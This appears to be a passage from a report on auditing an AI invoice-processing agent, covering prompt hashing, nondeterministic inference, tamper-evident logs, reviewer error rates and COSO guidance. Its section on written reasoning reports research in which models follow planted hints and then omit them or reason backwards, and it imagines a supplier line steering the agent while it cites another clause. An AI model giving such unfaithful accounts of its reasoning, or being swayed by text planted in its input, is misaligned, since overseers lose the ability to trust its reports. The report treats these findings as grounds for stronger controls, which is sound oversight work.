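The auditor can then check every invoice instead of a sample. Suppose November's 10,000 records contain three prompt hashes. Two match approved tickets, and the third appears on 14 invoices, all from one hour on the 12th. Someone ran an unapproved prompt and then restored the old one. An hourly comparison of the live prompt with the approved text might have missed this, but the invoice records would show it, along with the 14 invoices that clerks need to check.

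The same method works for tool definitions, payment policies and the harness. Approval also has to come before use, since a ticket approved on 20 November doesn't authorise a prompt that the agent used on the 18th.

A company can't hash the files of a hosted model because it can't see them, so the model entry in its records looks the same after a silent update.

The check also depends on the program that calculates the hashes. A developer who could edit that program might make it write the approved hash while the agent ran on a different prompt. The company should therefore restrict access to the program, as it does for the posting tool.

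### Running the invoice again

An auditor who doubts a record might run the same invoice through the agent again, but may get a different result even if the company has saved everything in the table.

In practice, rounding makes the answers vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely next word instead of picking at random.

Computers store most numbers in a model with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a sum. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result to 1,000. Adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A model does an enormous number of such sums for every word.

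The order of addition varies because the vendor's server handles many customers' requests together in batches, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identified this as the main cause of varying answers. Many people had blamed parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order. But the server gives the same answers if it receives exactly the same set of requests. The number of other requests arriving at the same moment varies, and a customer can neither see nor control it.

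To measure the effect, the lab gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

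The model gave Feynman's birthplace correctly either way. For the freight invoice, a similarly small difference might determine whether the model's next sentence is about the contract's freight clause or the $60 discrepancy, and the agent could then post the invoice in one case and refer it in the other.

### The price of identical answers

In a separate trial, the lab's method took 42 seconds on a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on the method in SGLang, a widely available program for running models. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing a reproducible answer could cut the whole batch's output by 56%. It suggested that this may be why reproducible serving was largely confined to debugging and verification.

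Reproducible runs have since become faster. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a standard shape, so that most of the ordinary fast software gives repeatable results. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size for the runs being compared. In November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported reproducible answers with a delay per token 4% to 17% longer than normal, compared with 67% longer to ten times as long for the existing reproducible modes.

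Reproducible arithmetic isn't enough. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the server also decides how to split a long prompt and which earlier calculations to reuse, so repeatability has to hold across the whole system. Thinking Machines Lab adds that a different processor or software version may still change the result.

This is mainly useful to a company that runs its own model. If the invoice company rented a server for two hours a night, at about $1,200 a month, a 17% slowdown would raise the bill to about $1,400. That seems a reasonable price for repeating any invoice exactly, provided the company can still get the same type of processor a year later. A company that uses a hosted model depends on the vendor to offer such a mode.

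Anthropic has instead removed the settings that customers used to reduce variation. According to Anthropic's *API versions*, the version of 21 October 2026 returns an error for any model if a request includes temperature or two related settings, `top_p` and `top_k`, which limit the model to the most likely tokens. Earlier API versions already rejected non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. Anthropic advises customers to guide the model through the prompt instead.

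The invoice company can therefore still set the temperature for Opus 4.5 if it stays on the older API version, but not for its replacement, Opus 5.5. It could also lose the setting by accident, since new releases of Anthropic's developer toolkits use the October version by default. Temperature zero never guaranteed identical answers, so losing the setting matters less for replay than for detecting silent updates. The test that uses almost-tied prompts to detect them works at the lowest temperature, which customers can no longer request from newer Claude models.

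### What a rerun is still good for

Even if the agent's answers vary between runs, the company can run the freight invoice 50 times, for a few dollars, to see how often the agent posts it. If the agent posts it twice and refers it 48 times, November's result was probably bad luck. If the agent posts it 40 times, it has a systematic weakness, and clerks should check the supplier's other invoices too.

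An auditor can learn very little from a single rerun. Suppose the agent refers this kind of invoice 95% of the time, but wrongly posted one. There is still a 60% chance that ten reruns in a row would all end in a referral, so the auditor shouldn't conclude from that result that someone had falsified the log. One matching rerun wouldn't show that the log was genuine either.

By February, Opus 4.5 will have retired, so the company won't be able to run the test. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models and hopes to make old ones available again someday, but an auditor with a deadline can't wait for that. Running the invoice on Opus 5.5 would show only how Opus 5.5 treats it. The company could therefore ask the auditor in December to choose invoices for reruns.

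### The agent's written reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Even if the record for the freight invoice contained the sentence "Clause 7 permits freight charges, so the invoice matches", that might not answer the auditor's question about why the agent reached its decision.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what produced its answer. In one set of experiments, researchers added a hint such as "the answer is C" to a question. The models usually chose C, even on questions where they would often have chosen another answer without the hint. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another case, a model given a trigonometry problem and the hint "the answer is 4" wrote out several steps of arithmetic that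 ended in 4. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had worked backwards from the hint.

An invoice can easily contain a hint. If the supplier had printed "Freight agreed with your finance team" at the bottom, the agent might have posted the invoice because of that line but still cited clause 7 in its explanation.

Written reasoning can also contain errors that didn't affect the result. Barez and colleagues describe models that miscalculate a figure in one step and then use the correct figure later without mentioning the change. So an auditor who finds a wrong subtotal in the agent's reasoning can't infer that the posted amount is wrong.

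The evidence is mixed. The hint experiments used models from 2025, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that such tests can overstate the problem. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though far from perfect. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it for the task, and other findings that it can be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on an answer.

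*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found similarly mixed results in 16 more recent models when it removed one sentence at a time from their reasoning. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the removals changed the answer, while some models trained to reason depended much more on their steps. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was false, because the remaining sentences may repeat the missing point. The invoice agent's written steps are perhaps more trustworthy when it adds up 30 lines than when it decides whether a surcharge is acceptable.

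The company may not receive the full reasoning anyway. On Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic omits the reasoning text unless the customer asks for it in "summarized" form. If the company does ask, its log will contain a summary of an account that may itself be incomplete. The company should label it as a summary so that nobody mistakes it for the model's own words.

### Finding a cause without the reasons

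Changing the input is a better way to find out what influenced the agent. While Opus 4.5 is still available, the company could run the freight invoice 50 times as received and 50 times without the supplier's line about the finance team. If the agent posts the invoice 40 times with the line and three times without it, the line clearly matters, even though the agent's reasons left it out. The company can run this test because the log contains the exact input.

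The company would have to run each trial from the beginning, because a developer can't remove one sentence from the invoice and resume the agent's work at the last step. With some newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic returns an error if a customer edits an earlier message or the system prompt and then sends back reasoning the model produced later in the conversation.

For most invoices, the auditor doesn't need to know why the agent made the entry. When a clerk posts an invoice, the auditor checks whether the order and the contract support the entry, not what the clerk was thinking. The harness could require the agent to cite evidence that someone can check, such as "contract 2026-114, clause 7, freight up to $75". If the clause allows the charge, the entry is right even if the agent was following the supplier's hint. But the cause matters once the auditor finds an error, because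 the company has to work out which other invoices the same weakness affected.

### Could someone have altered the log?

Records that a developer can edit are poor evidence against that developer. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* argues that if a company can't show that nobody silently altered its logs, the logs have zero value as evidence. The author was building a tool for signing logs and so has a stake in the argument. "Zero" also seems too strong, since auditors have long relied on ordinary system logs when access controls limit who can edit them. An agent's log should have the same controls, and the agent's account should be able to add records but not change or delete them.

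Hashes can help reveal altered records with little extra work. Each record includes the hash of the one before it, so if someone changed the record of November's freight invoice, the hash in the next record would no longer match. An administrator with full access could hide the change by recalculating every later hash. To detect this, the company can send the latest hash each evening to someone outside the IT department, such as the internal auditors. A chain rewritten after that won't match their copy.

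This protects a record only once the company has sent the hash, and it doesn't show that the record was true or that the log is complete. The accounting system provides an independent check on both. If it lists 8,412 entries posted by the agent's account in November and the log contains 8,410, two invoices went through without a record. The amounts and times should also match.

### Retention, privacy and cost

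The European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that high-risk AI systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime (*Article 12*). Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months (*Article 26*). Article 19, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, sets the same minimum for providers.

Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, these duties will begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Except for systems intended for public authorities, a high-risk system already in service by the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company's change records could therefore help show whether the Act covers its system.

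The invoice agent is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers eight areas, including employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The full list at datenrecht.ch, a Swiss website on data law, includes nothing like matching supplier invoices. That might change if the company also used the agent's records to rate its clerks' performance, since employment includes managing workers.

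Six months would be too short for an audit in any case. An auditor reviewing the financial year that ends on 31 December 2026 may still have questions in February 2027 about an invoice posted on 5 January 2026. The company needs to keep each record until the audit is over, which means about 14 months for January's invoices, and other laws may require longer. It can't rely on the vendor for this. Anthropic, for example, requires 30 days' retention of customers' data for Claude Fable 5.2, which wouldn't cover a question in February about a record from November.

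A general retention policy may not be enough either. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that most mid-sized companies have such policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The invoice company could test both each quarter by picking a random invoice and asking IT for its complete record.

Longer retention also creates a privacy problem. Invoices from self-employed suppliers may include home addresses and bank details, and a log of everything the agent read contains a second copy of them. The EU's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. The company can reduce the copying by storing each invoice and contract once, in an archive with restricted access, and putting only a hash and a reference in the log. It must then keep the archive for as long as the log, because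 a hash can confirm that a contract is the one the agent read but can't be used to reconstruct it.

An agent's logs cost little to store but take a person a long time to review. At roughly four characters a token, the 21,000 tokens for each invoice take up about 84 kilobytes, so a year of 120,000 invoices comes to about 10 gigabytes, without the scanned images. Storing that much text costs less than a dollar a month at ordinary cloud prices. If an auditor needs 20 minutes to follow one invoice through its record, 60 invoices take 20 hours, while a program can compare all 120,000 prompt hashes with the approved list in a few seconds.

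## Can checks on an agent's actions make up for weak control over changes?

A log helps the company explain in February what its agent did in November. An output control works sooner, by checking what the agent produces or does. The check applies to every version of the model, so it still works if the vendor replaces the model overnight.

KPMG (2026) warns that companies may be able to rely only to a limited extent on vendors' controls to keep AI output reliable, so the invoice company needs its own checks. In auditing, a compensating control is one that makes up for a weakness in another control. AS 2201 requires it to be precise enough to prevent or detect an error that would matter to investors.

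### Five checks on the invoice agent

Accounts payable departments used most of these checks long before they had agents. Preventive controls stop a wrong action before it happens, and detective controls find one that has already happened.

| Check | Type | In the invoice company | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Preventive | The posting tool rejects any invoice of $5,000 or more | A wrong invoice for $4,000 |
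| Match to order and receipt | Preventive | A program rejects a bill for 12 chairs if the warehouse received 10 | The right amount in the wrong account |
| Duplicate screen | Preventive | A program stops a second invoice with the same supplier, amount and reference | A duplicate with a new reference |
| Reconciliation | Detective | A program compares the invoices received each day with those posted or referred | An invoice posted for the wrong amount |
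| Review of a sample | Detective | A clerk rematches 500 invoices a month | Any error in the other 9,500 |

A limit on each invoice doesn't limit the total. A supplier could split a $9,000 bill into two of $4,500, and both would pass. The posting tool should also add up everything billed against an order and stop when the total exceeds the order's value. A daily cap helps too. An agent that normally posts $400,000 a day could be capped at $600,000, which would stop it if a fault made it post far too much.

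*Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a paper by the consulting firm Uniqus Consultech, recommends using ordinary code, independent of the agent, to match each invoice to its order and receipt. The order and receipt come from the accounting system, but the invoice may be a scan that only the agent has read, so the code may have to rely on the agent's figures. If the agent misreads a $3,960 invoice as $3,900, the code will wrongly match it to a $3,900 order. *MADP* (2026) describes an invoice-processing system that checks in code whether the line items add up and whether the subtotal plus tax equals the total. A misread total would usually fail such a check.

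Reconciliation detects missing invoices. If 330 arrive in a day and the agent posts 277 and refers 50, someone has to find the other three.

### Why payments and deletions need a check beforehand

A detective control is most useful when somebody can still undo the action. A clerk can reverse a wrong posting with another entry, but once the company has paid, it depends on the recipient to return the money. An honest supplier will probably return it, but someone who sent a false invoice won't.

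The value of a review therefore depends on when the company pays its invoices. Suppose it pays each invoice ten days after posting, to earn discounts, and a clerk reviews the month's sample on the 30th. By then the company has paid every invoice posted in the first 20 days, including about two-thirds of the wrong ones. If it paid after 30 days, the clerk would do the same review before nearly all the payments were made.

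*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes letting an automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions while still requiring human review for irreversible or high-impact ones. The invoice agent's rights already follow this division, since it can post invoices but not release payments. Uniqus Consultech also recommends independently verifying any change to a supplier's bank details and placing a hold on it before the next payment run.

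Deletions cause a similar problem. If an agent deletes a purchase order it mistakes for a duplicate, a reconciliation may reveal the gap but can't restore the order. The company can avoid this by giving the agent a tool that can only mark orders as void, and having a separate program remove void orders after 90 days. The company can then reverse a mistaken deletion during those 90 days, just as a hold on payments gives it a few days to catch a wrong payment.

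### How soon would a review show a rise in errors?

Suppose the agent posts 2% of invoices wrongly, and a silent update on 1 November doubles the rate to 4%. A clerk who rematches a random 500 invoices should find about 20 errors instead of 10. At the old rate, the standard deviation of that count, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

√(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.1

So 20 errors is about three standard deviations above normal, and the rise would probably show within a month. But 20 is only the average, so the clerk may find fewer. If the company investigates only when the count reaches 20, it has a 53% chance of noticing the rise in November. If it investigates at 17, the chance is 78%, with a false alarm about once every three years.

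Even when the alarm works, it comes after 400 wrong postings, 200 more than usual. The clerk has found about 20 of these, and the other 380 are still in the accounts. If the update arrives in the middle of the month, half the sample predates it, and the chance of finding the 17 errors that trigger an alarm falls to about one in three.

Checking more often reduces the damage but takes more time. The table assumes five minutes to rematch an invoice.

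| Check | Clerk time a month | Extra wrong postings by the first result |
|---|---|---|
| 500 invoices a month | 42 hours | 200 |
| 500 invoices a week | 180 hours | 46 |
| Every invoice, every day | 830 hours | 7 |
| Automatic count of referrals over ten days | None | 66 |

The company could instead spread the monthly 500 over the month, at about 115 a week. The average weekly count would rise only from 2.3 errors to 4.6. That increase is hard to distinguish from chance, so the clerk would have to combine several weeks of results. But the clerk would find large faults sooner. If the error rate jumped to 10%, the clerk would find about 11 errors in the first week, after about 180 extra wrong postings instead of the 800 that would build up in a month.

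Counting referrals takes little effort because a program can do it for every invoice. Suppose the agent normally refers 16% of invoices to clerks. If all the new errors are invoices that it should have referred, the share falls to 14%. Over ten days, clerks would receive about 462 invoices instead of 528, again about three standard deviations from normal. Uniqus Consultech considers such rates useful signals but not proof. The share may have fallen because suppliers sent easier invoices, and counting referrals won't detect an invoice that the agent was right to post but entered for the wrong amount.

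### How often do reviewers miss errors?

The calculation for the monthly sample assumes that the clerk recognises every wrong invoice. Recent experiments suggest that this is too optimistic.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers a task much like checking invoices. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had planted errors in four of the seven figures that counted towards the results. The workers caught 82% of mistyped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the task's rules.

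An unlisted freight charge is more like a rule-based error than a mistyped digit. The agent has copied the amount correctly, so to catch the error, the clerk has to know that the contract doesn't allow the charge.

A bonus for the most accurate workers had no consistent effect. But workers rejected fewer figures when they had to enter the correct value for each one they rejected. A company that makes clerks fill in a long form for every error they report may therefore receive fewer error reports.

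These workers were not accountants, and more than half of the figures they checked were wrong. In the invoice sample, only 2% to 4% would be wrong, and people tend to miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In one study in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), labellers missed more than half of the targets when these made up 10% of the items. Combining several people's judgments made this worse, because a group is likely to be wrong when most of its members are. So if two or three clerks check the same invoice, one objection should be enough to hold it.

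Professionals miss many errors too. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked finance and human resources managers to review five documents with built-in errors. They told each manager that the documents came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. The label had no significant effect on average. But among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, calling the system an employee instead of a tool reduced the share of errors caught by 7 percentage points, or 16%. This implies that these managers caught only about 44% of the errors even when told that a tool had produced the documents.

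The label's effect is uncertain because the group was small. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the trial's registration, lists an expected analysis sample of about 790 people. If the final number was similar, only about 60 managers from such organisations saw each label.

Reviewers may also defer to AI more when it is too harsh than when it is too lenient. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review an exercise that had been given a plainly wrong grade of 5 out of 10. When the work deserved an 8, the teachers' own grades were 22% further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had given the 5 than if they thought a colleague had. When it deserved a 2, whether they thought the grader was an AI or a colleague made no significant difference. Grading is only a loose analogy, but if clerks behave similarly,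 they may be more likely to accept an agent's wrong refusal than its wrong approval. Accepting a wrong refusal would be the safer mistake for the company.

Showing reviewers how the agent reached its answer may not help much. In user studies from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate. The clerk should therefore match each sampled invoice before seeing what the agent did. Uniqus Consultech similarly advises reviewers of significant judgments to write down what they expect before reading the agent's reasons.

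### What missed errors do to the monthly sample

A clerk who catches only half the errors would find about 5 in the sample of 500 at the old rate and 10 at the new one. The company would underestimate both rates, and its chance of noticing the rise in the first month would fall from 78% to about 54%, with a similar rate of false alarms. It would have to sample 1,000 invoices to restore the original chance.

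A change in the clerk's attention can do more harm, because it can hide a change in the agent. Suppose the clerk catches 80% of errors in October but only 40% during a busy November. If the agent's errors double from 10 to 20 over the same period, the clerk finds about eight in both months. The clerk's attention is likely to drop during the year-end close. CFO Magazine describes a reviewer "rubber-stamping 200 exceptions at 6pm on day two of close".

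*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends planting known errors among the items under review to measure how many the reviewers catch. The invoice company could add 20 wrong invoices to each month's sample, in a review copy so that nobody pays them. If the clerk catches ten, the sample probably contains about twice as many real errors as the clerk found. Twenty cases give only a rough estimate, since the real catch rate could be from about 27% to 73%. Six months of results would narrow that range considerably.

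Planted errors may also keep clerks from assuming that the agent is always right. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) tested how such an assumption affects a reviewer by having one AI model check briefs drafted by another. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they really did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. People may react differently, but a clerk who has found no errors for weeks has a similar reason to check less.

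### If clerks must recheck everything, why use an agent?

Rematching every invoice would take as long as doing without the agent, but reviewing the agent's work can be faster. In the system *MADP* describes, reviewing a flagged invoice took about 45 seconds, compared with 120 for processing one manually. At that ratio, reviewing every invoice would still take the company about 310 hours a month, down from 830 for manual processing, and the clerks would miss some errors. If the company rechecks less, it relies on the agent in COSO's sense, which BDO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains as depending on AI output without sufficiently redoing or independently validating the work.

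The company can reduce the work by reviewing the invoices where an error would cost most. Lijo derives a threshold for this. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, R the minutes to fix it straight away, and c the minutes it costs if nobody finds it until later. Checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above

κ / (c − R)

Suppose checking an invoice takes five minutes and fixing an error takes ten. If an overlooked freight charge takes an hour to fix later, the threshold is 5 / (60 − 10), or 10%, so checking every such invoice wouldn't be worthwhile even at a 4% error rate. If a wrong payment to a new supplier takes ten hours to fix, the threshold falls to 0.85%, and a clerk should check every new supplier's invoice. The formula counts only time, so the company also has to convert any money it might lose into minutes.

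This approach can miss errors among the invoices that the company considers safe. A new model may start to misread invoices from a supplier that never caused trouble, so some of the sample should still be random. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments in a US food assistance programme. When the AI detected fewer errors than the researchers had assumed, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing only the cases it flagged, and 25 reached it by combining this with ordinary review. The combination did better partly because ordinary review can find errors in cases the AI didn't flag.

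An update can also increase the review an agent needs without making it less accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. For the invoice company, a difference that size would mean 960 more reviews a month, or about 80 hours.

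### Keeping the decisive rule in ordinary code

A rule in ordinary code can check all 10,000 invoices in seconds, without fatigue. It also tends to be better than a language model at finding wrong numbers. *PaperAnchor* (2026) compared the two on figures in AI-written research papers. Of 13 errors found by a human checker, a program that recalculated the figures caught 11, and an AI auditor caught two. The sample is small, but checking an invoice's arithmetic is a similar task.

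*TRACE* (2026) gives an example of an agent that passed a $45,000 invoice because the procedure it had read didn't require a review by the purchasing department below $50,000. The company's current policy set the limit at $25,000, but nobody had updated the procedure. The supplier's record also contained a field showing that purchasing had to review its invoices, but the agent ignored that field because the procedure didn't mention it.

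A limit in code could have been out of date too, but it would have been a single number with an owner, and a ticket to change the policy could have included updating it. The code could also have blocked any invoice with that field set, regardless of the procedure.

The company can move only so much into code, because it bought the agent to handle invoices that require reading a contract. If every invoice had to pass the old fixed rule before posting, the agent could post only those the rule would have posted without it.

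The company can instead let the code set the outer limits and the agent decide within them. Suppose the code sends any invoice more than $100 above its order to a clerk, and posts other matching invoices that are up to 2% above. The agent reads the contract and decides on invoices that are more than 2% but no more than $100 above their orders. If it wrongly approved 400 of these in a month, the company would overpay by at most $40,000. With only the $5,000 limit, 400 wrong invoices could cost almost $2 million. The $100 limit would hold whatever model the vendor ran, as long as the code received the right figures.

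The company then has to control changes to the code that checks the agent's actions as strictly as it controlled changes to the old accounting software. Someone who raised the limit from $100 to $10,000 would remove most of the protection without touching the agent. But the ordinary change procedure works well for a single number in code, and the auditor can benchmark the check.

This works for amounts, but many accounting errors don't change what the company pays. If a new model starts recording $4,000 repairs as equipment, the invoices will still match their orders and pass the duplicate screen, but the company will overstate its profit for the year. An invoice posted in January for goods that arrived in December causes a similar error. Code can catch some of these errors, for example by comparing the posting date with the date on the goods receipt, but deciding whether a repair counts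 as equipment often requires judgment. The company should include more repair invoices in its sample and have an experienced accountant review them before the books close.

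## What do auditors, standard-setters and regulators now ask for?

The invoice company can choose its own checks, but its management has to judge them against a published framework. This is usually COSO's 2013 framework, which sets out 17 principles in five groups. In February 2026, COSO explained how to apply those principles to generative AI in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett and colleagues, 2026).

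COSO's new text on generative AI leaves all 17 principles of its framework unchanged. According to KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), the text is guidance, not an update to the framework, and doesn't list every risk or control. A company can depart from it, though its auditor may well ask why.

The guidance sorts AI into eight types by what it does, and the invoice agent belongs to at least four of them. The agent extracts data from scanned invoices, processes transactions (COSO's example is matching supplier invoices to purchase orders), looks up information in contracts, and chooses its own steps. KPMG warns that a company that assesses each capability separately can miss errors in the handoff between them, such as a misread total that happens to match the purchase order.

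### Prompts and indexes as configuration items

Under COSO's Principle 11, which covers general controls over technology, a company should treat models, their configurations and the indexes that agents search as configuration items, with the same access controls and change management as any other IT asset. Prompts need a version history, an approval procedure and a rollback plan. Each important item, including the system prompt and the retrieval data, should also have a named owner.

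KPMG's handbook leads to much the same conclusion under the older rules, because its program-change controls already cover settings as well as code. COSO's list is still useful to a company whose developers think of a prompt as text rather than as a setting.

COSO also asks for a separation of duties in which whoever configures the AI has no authority to approve or review its output. An ordinary change ticket doesn't provide this, because it only keeps the person who writes a change from approving that change. Suppose the head of accounts payable can edit the agent's prompt and also reviews the monthly sample of invoices. They could tell the agent to accept unlisted freight charges and then pass those charges in the sample. A second person's approval of the prompt might not prevent this if the new wording looked harmless.

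For areas of significant impact, COSO recommends an AI "bill of materials" with enough information to support an audit. Its examples are logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, parameters and plugins. Elsewhere, COSO adds inputs, source references and any confidence scores. The aim is "traceability, not paperwork", so the amount of documentation should depend on the stakes.

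The invoice company would need somewhat more than COSO's examples, which mention references to sources but not the text itself, and leave out tool definitions.

The guidance's sample inventory entry for a tool that reads invoices looks complete but is too vague about the model, which it lists as "third-party (GPT-4o)". That name covers several snapshots, so a company that copied the entry couldn't say which one it had tested.

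### Vendor changes before they take effect

COSO's Principle 9 concerns significant change, which includes changes to the model, its training data, prompts, connections to documents, and safety filters. COSO expects the company to reassess the risk of these changes "before, not after, they affect operations". This includes changes made by a vendor, which may call for independent verification or a requirement that the vendor give notice.

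The company can do this when it chooses the date, as with its move from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, but not when a fault arises in the vendor's serving software, because that change takes effect before anyone at the company knows about it. A duty to give notice wouldn't have helped with Anthropic's 2025 faults either, since Anthropic took weeks to find them.

COSO acknowledges that AI systems can change "without visible notice". In one of its case studies, a legal team used an AI tool to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. An unexpected update to the vendor's software for reading scanned documents made the results worse. Quarterly monitoring flagged the problem, and the team went back to the old version within 24 hours.

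The outcome was good, but it depended on having time and an old version to return to, and the invoice company may not have either. If a bad update arrived the day after a quarterly check, the agent would process almost 30,000 invoices before the next check. A customer of a hosted model can return to an old version only until the vendor retires it.

COSO's guidance also leaves companies to decide how many cases to test and how often. It recommends testing before and after deployment, periodic retesting, and separate evaluations to find the gradual decline that routine monitoring misses. A company could claim to have followed this advice after testing only 25 invoices. A document meant for every industry could hardly set a single figure, but an auditor can't assess the test without a figure.

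A new model can change which items an agent posts even if the confidence threshold stays the same. In COSO's example of automatic posting, an agent posts an item only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the item breaks no policy. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and sampling follows. Suppose the invoice company sets the threshold at 0.95, and 8,400 invoices a month exceed it. A new model that gives higher confidence scores might put 9,200 above it. If 10% of the extra 800 are wrong, the agent makes 80 more wrong postings a month. The company therefore has to validate the threshold again for every new model. COSO also asks for regular monitoring of the model's behaviour in this example, which might reveal the increase in postings.

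COSO suggests that AI can help here, for instance by comparing the outputs of independent models, but models from different makers often make the same mistakes.

In another of COSO's cases, an error arose without any change to the AI. An accounting team used AI to record expected expenses based on past invoices. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the system stopped recording the monthly expense. The team found the omission by comparing the month's figures with what it expected, and had to make an adjustment the following month. A complete record of prompts and model versions wouldn't have revealed the error, because the change was in the supplier's billing.

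### When does a company rely on AI?

How much evidence a company needs depends on whether it relies on the AI. COSO defines reliance as management depending on an AI system's outputs as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works.

COSO gives an example of each case. In the first, AI matches journal entries (the individual records in a company's accounts) to their supporting documents, and management approves the posting using only the AI's output. COSO counts this as reliance, even though a person approved every entry. In the second, which COSO doesn't count as reliance, AI suggests the matches, but the person responsible for the control redoes all or a sample of them and documents the review.

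If there is reliance, the company has to meet the usual standard of evidence for these controls. It needs to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain clearly the size and choice of its samples, record how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked. Without reliance, it may need proportionately less evidence.

The words "or a sample" don't specify how large the sample must be. A clerk at the invoice company rematches 500 of the 10,000 invoices each month, but 20 would also be a sample. If any sample were enough, almost every company could say that it didn't rely on its AI, and would then need less evidence. BDO's explanation of the term is stricter, because it treats a company as relying on AI unless the company *sufficiently* redoes or independently validates the work. That seems the better reading, because when the clerk rematches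 500 invoices, nobody independently checks the other 9,500, and the company depends on the agent for whichever of those it posted.

The order of events supports the same conclusion. In COSO's second example, the AI only suggests a match and a person decides, whereas the invoice agent posts entries first and the clerk looks at a few of them afterwards.

Because the definition concerns evidence about a control, the company can rely less on the agent by choosing a different control. If ordinary code does the matching and the agent decides only on differences of up to $100, the company can name the code as its main control over the amount. It still relies on the agent for those decisions, for the choice of account, and for any figure that only the agent has read from the scan.

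How clerks check invoices also matters. A clerk who "rechecks" an invoice using only the agent's summary is in the same position as the manager in COSO's first example.

### What the audit firms make of it

Deloitte and KPMG both see COSO's text as an addition to the 2013 framework but stress different things. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* calls for a shift from point-in-time assurance to continuous monitoring, because generative AI's outcomes vary and "set-and-forget" doesn't work. It suggests monitoring the number and size of transactions and the percentage that people override.

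The first two measures would help the invoice company notice a sudden rise in postings. Override rates are less useful to it because nobody reviews, or has the chance to override, most of the invoices the agent posts. Even among reviewed invoices, a drop in overrides could mean either that the agent has improved or that the clerk has stopped looking closely.

Deloitte also advises management to agree early with its internal and external auditors on what evidence will be enough. This is practical advice for a company whose model retires on 22 January.

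KPMG puts more weight on where each risk arises, noting that controls over the whole organisation, such as an AI policy or a committee, may not be precise enough for a risk that arises at one step. For example, an annual committee review wouldn't stop an invoice with an unlisted freight charge. KPMG also notes that companies need to validate dashboards and confidence scores before treating them as evidence, and that the methods for this are still developing.

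KPMG's most demanding point is that when a company finds a problem and changes the AI's design, it should also consider whether the problem reveals a deficiency in its controls. Suppose the invoice company finds in June that its agent accepts freight charges it should refer, and a developer corrects the prompt. Even if the ticket is in order, the company still has to ask how long the agent had been accepting these charges, what it posted, and whether another check would have caught the errors. Developers adjust prompts often, and many of the changes don't fix a fault, so the ticket should show whether this one does.

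Accountants' professional bodies have begun to address the first step, finding where a company uses AI. In October 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) issued a practice aid that advises auditors to establish early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting, whether directly or through other parts of the business (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). The aid also covers how AI differs from standard automation and how this may affect the auditor's view of risk.

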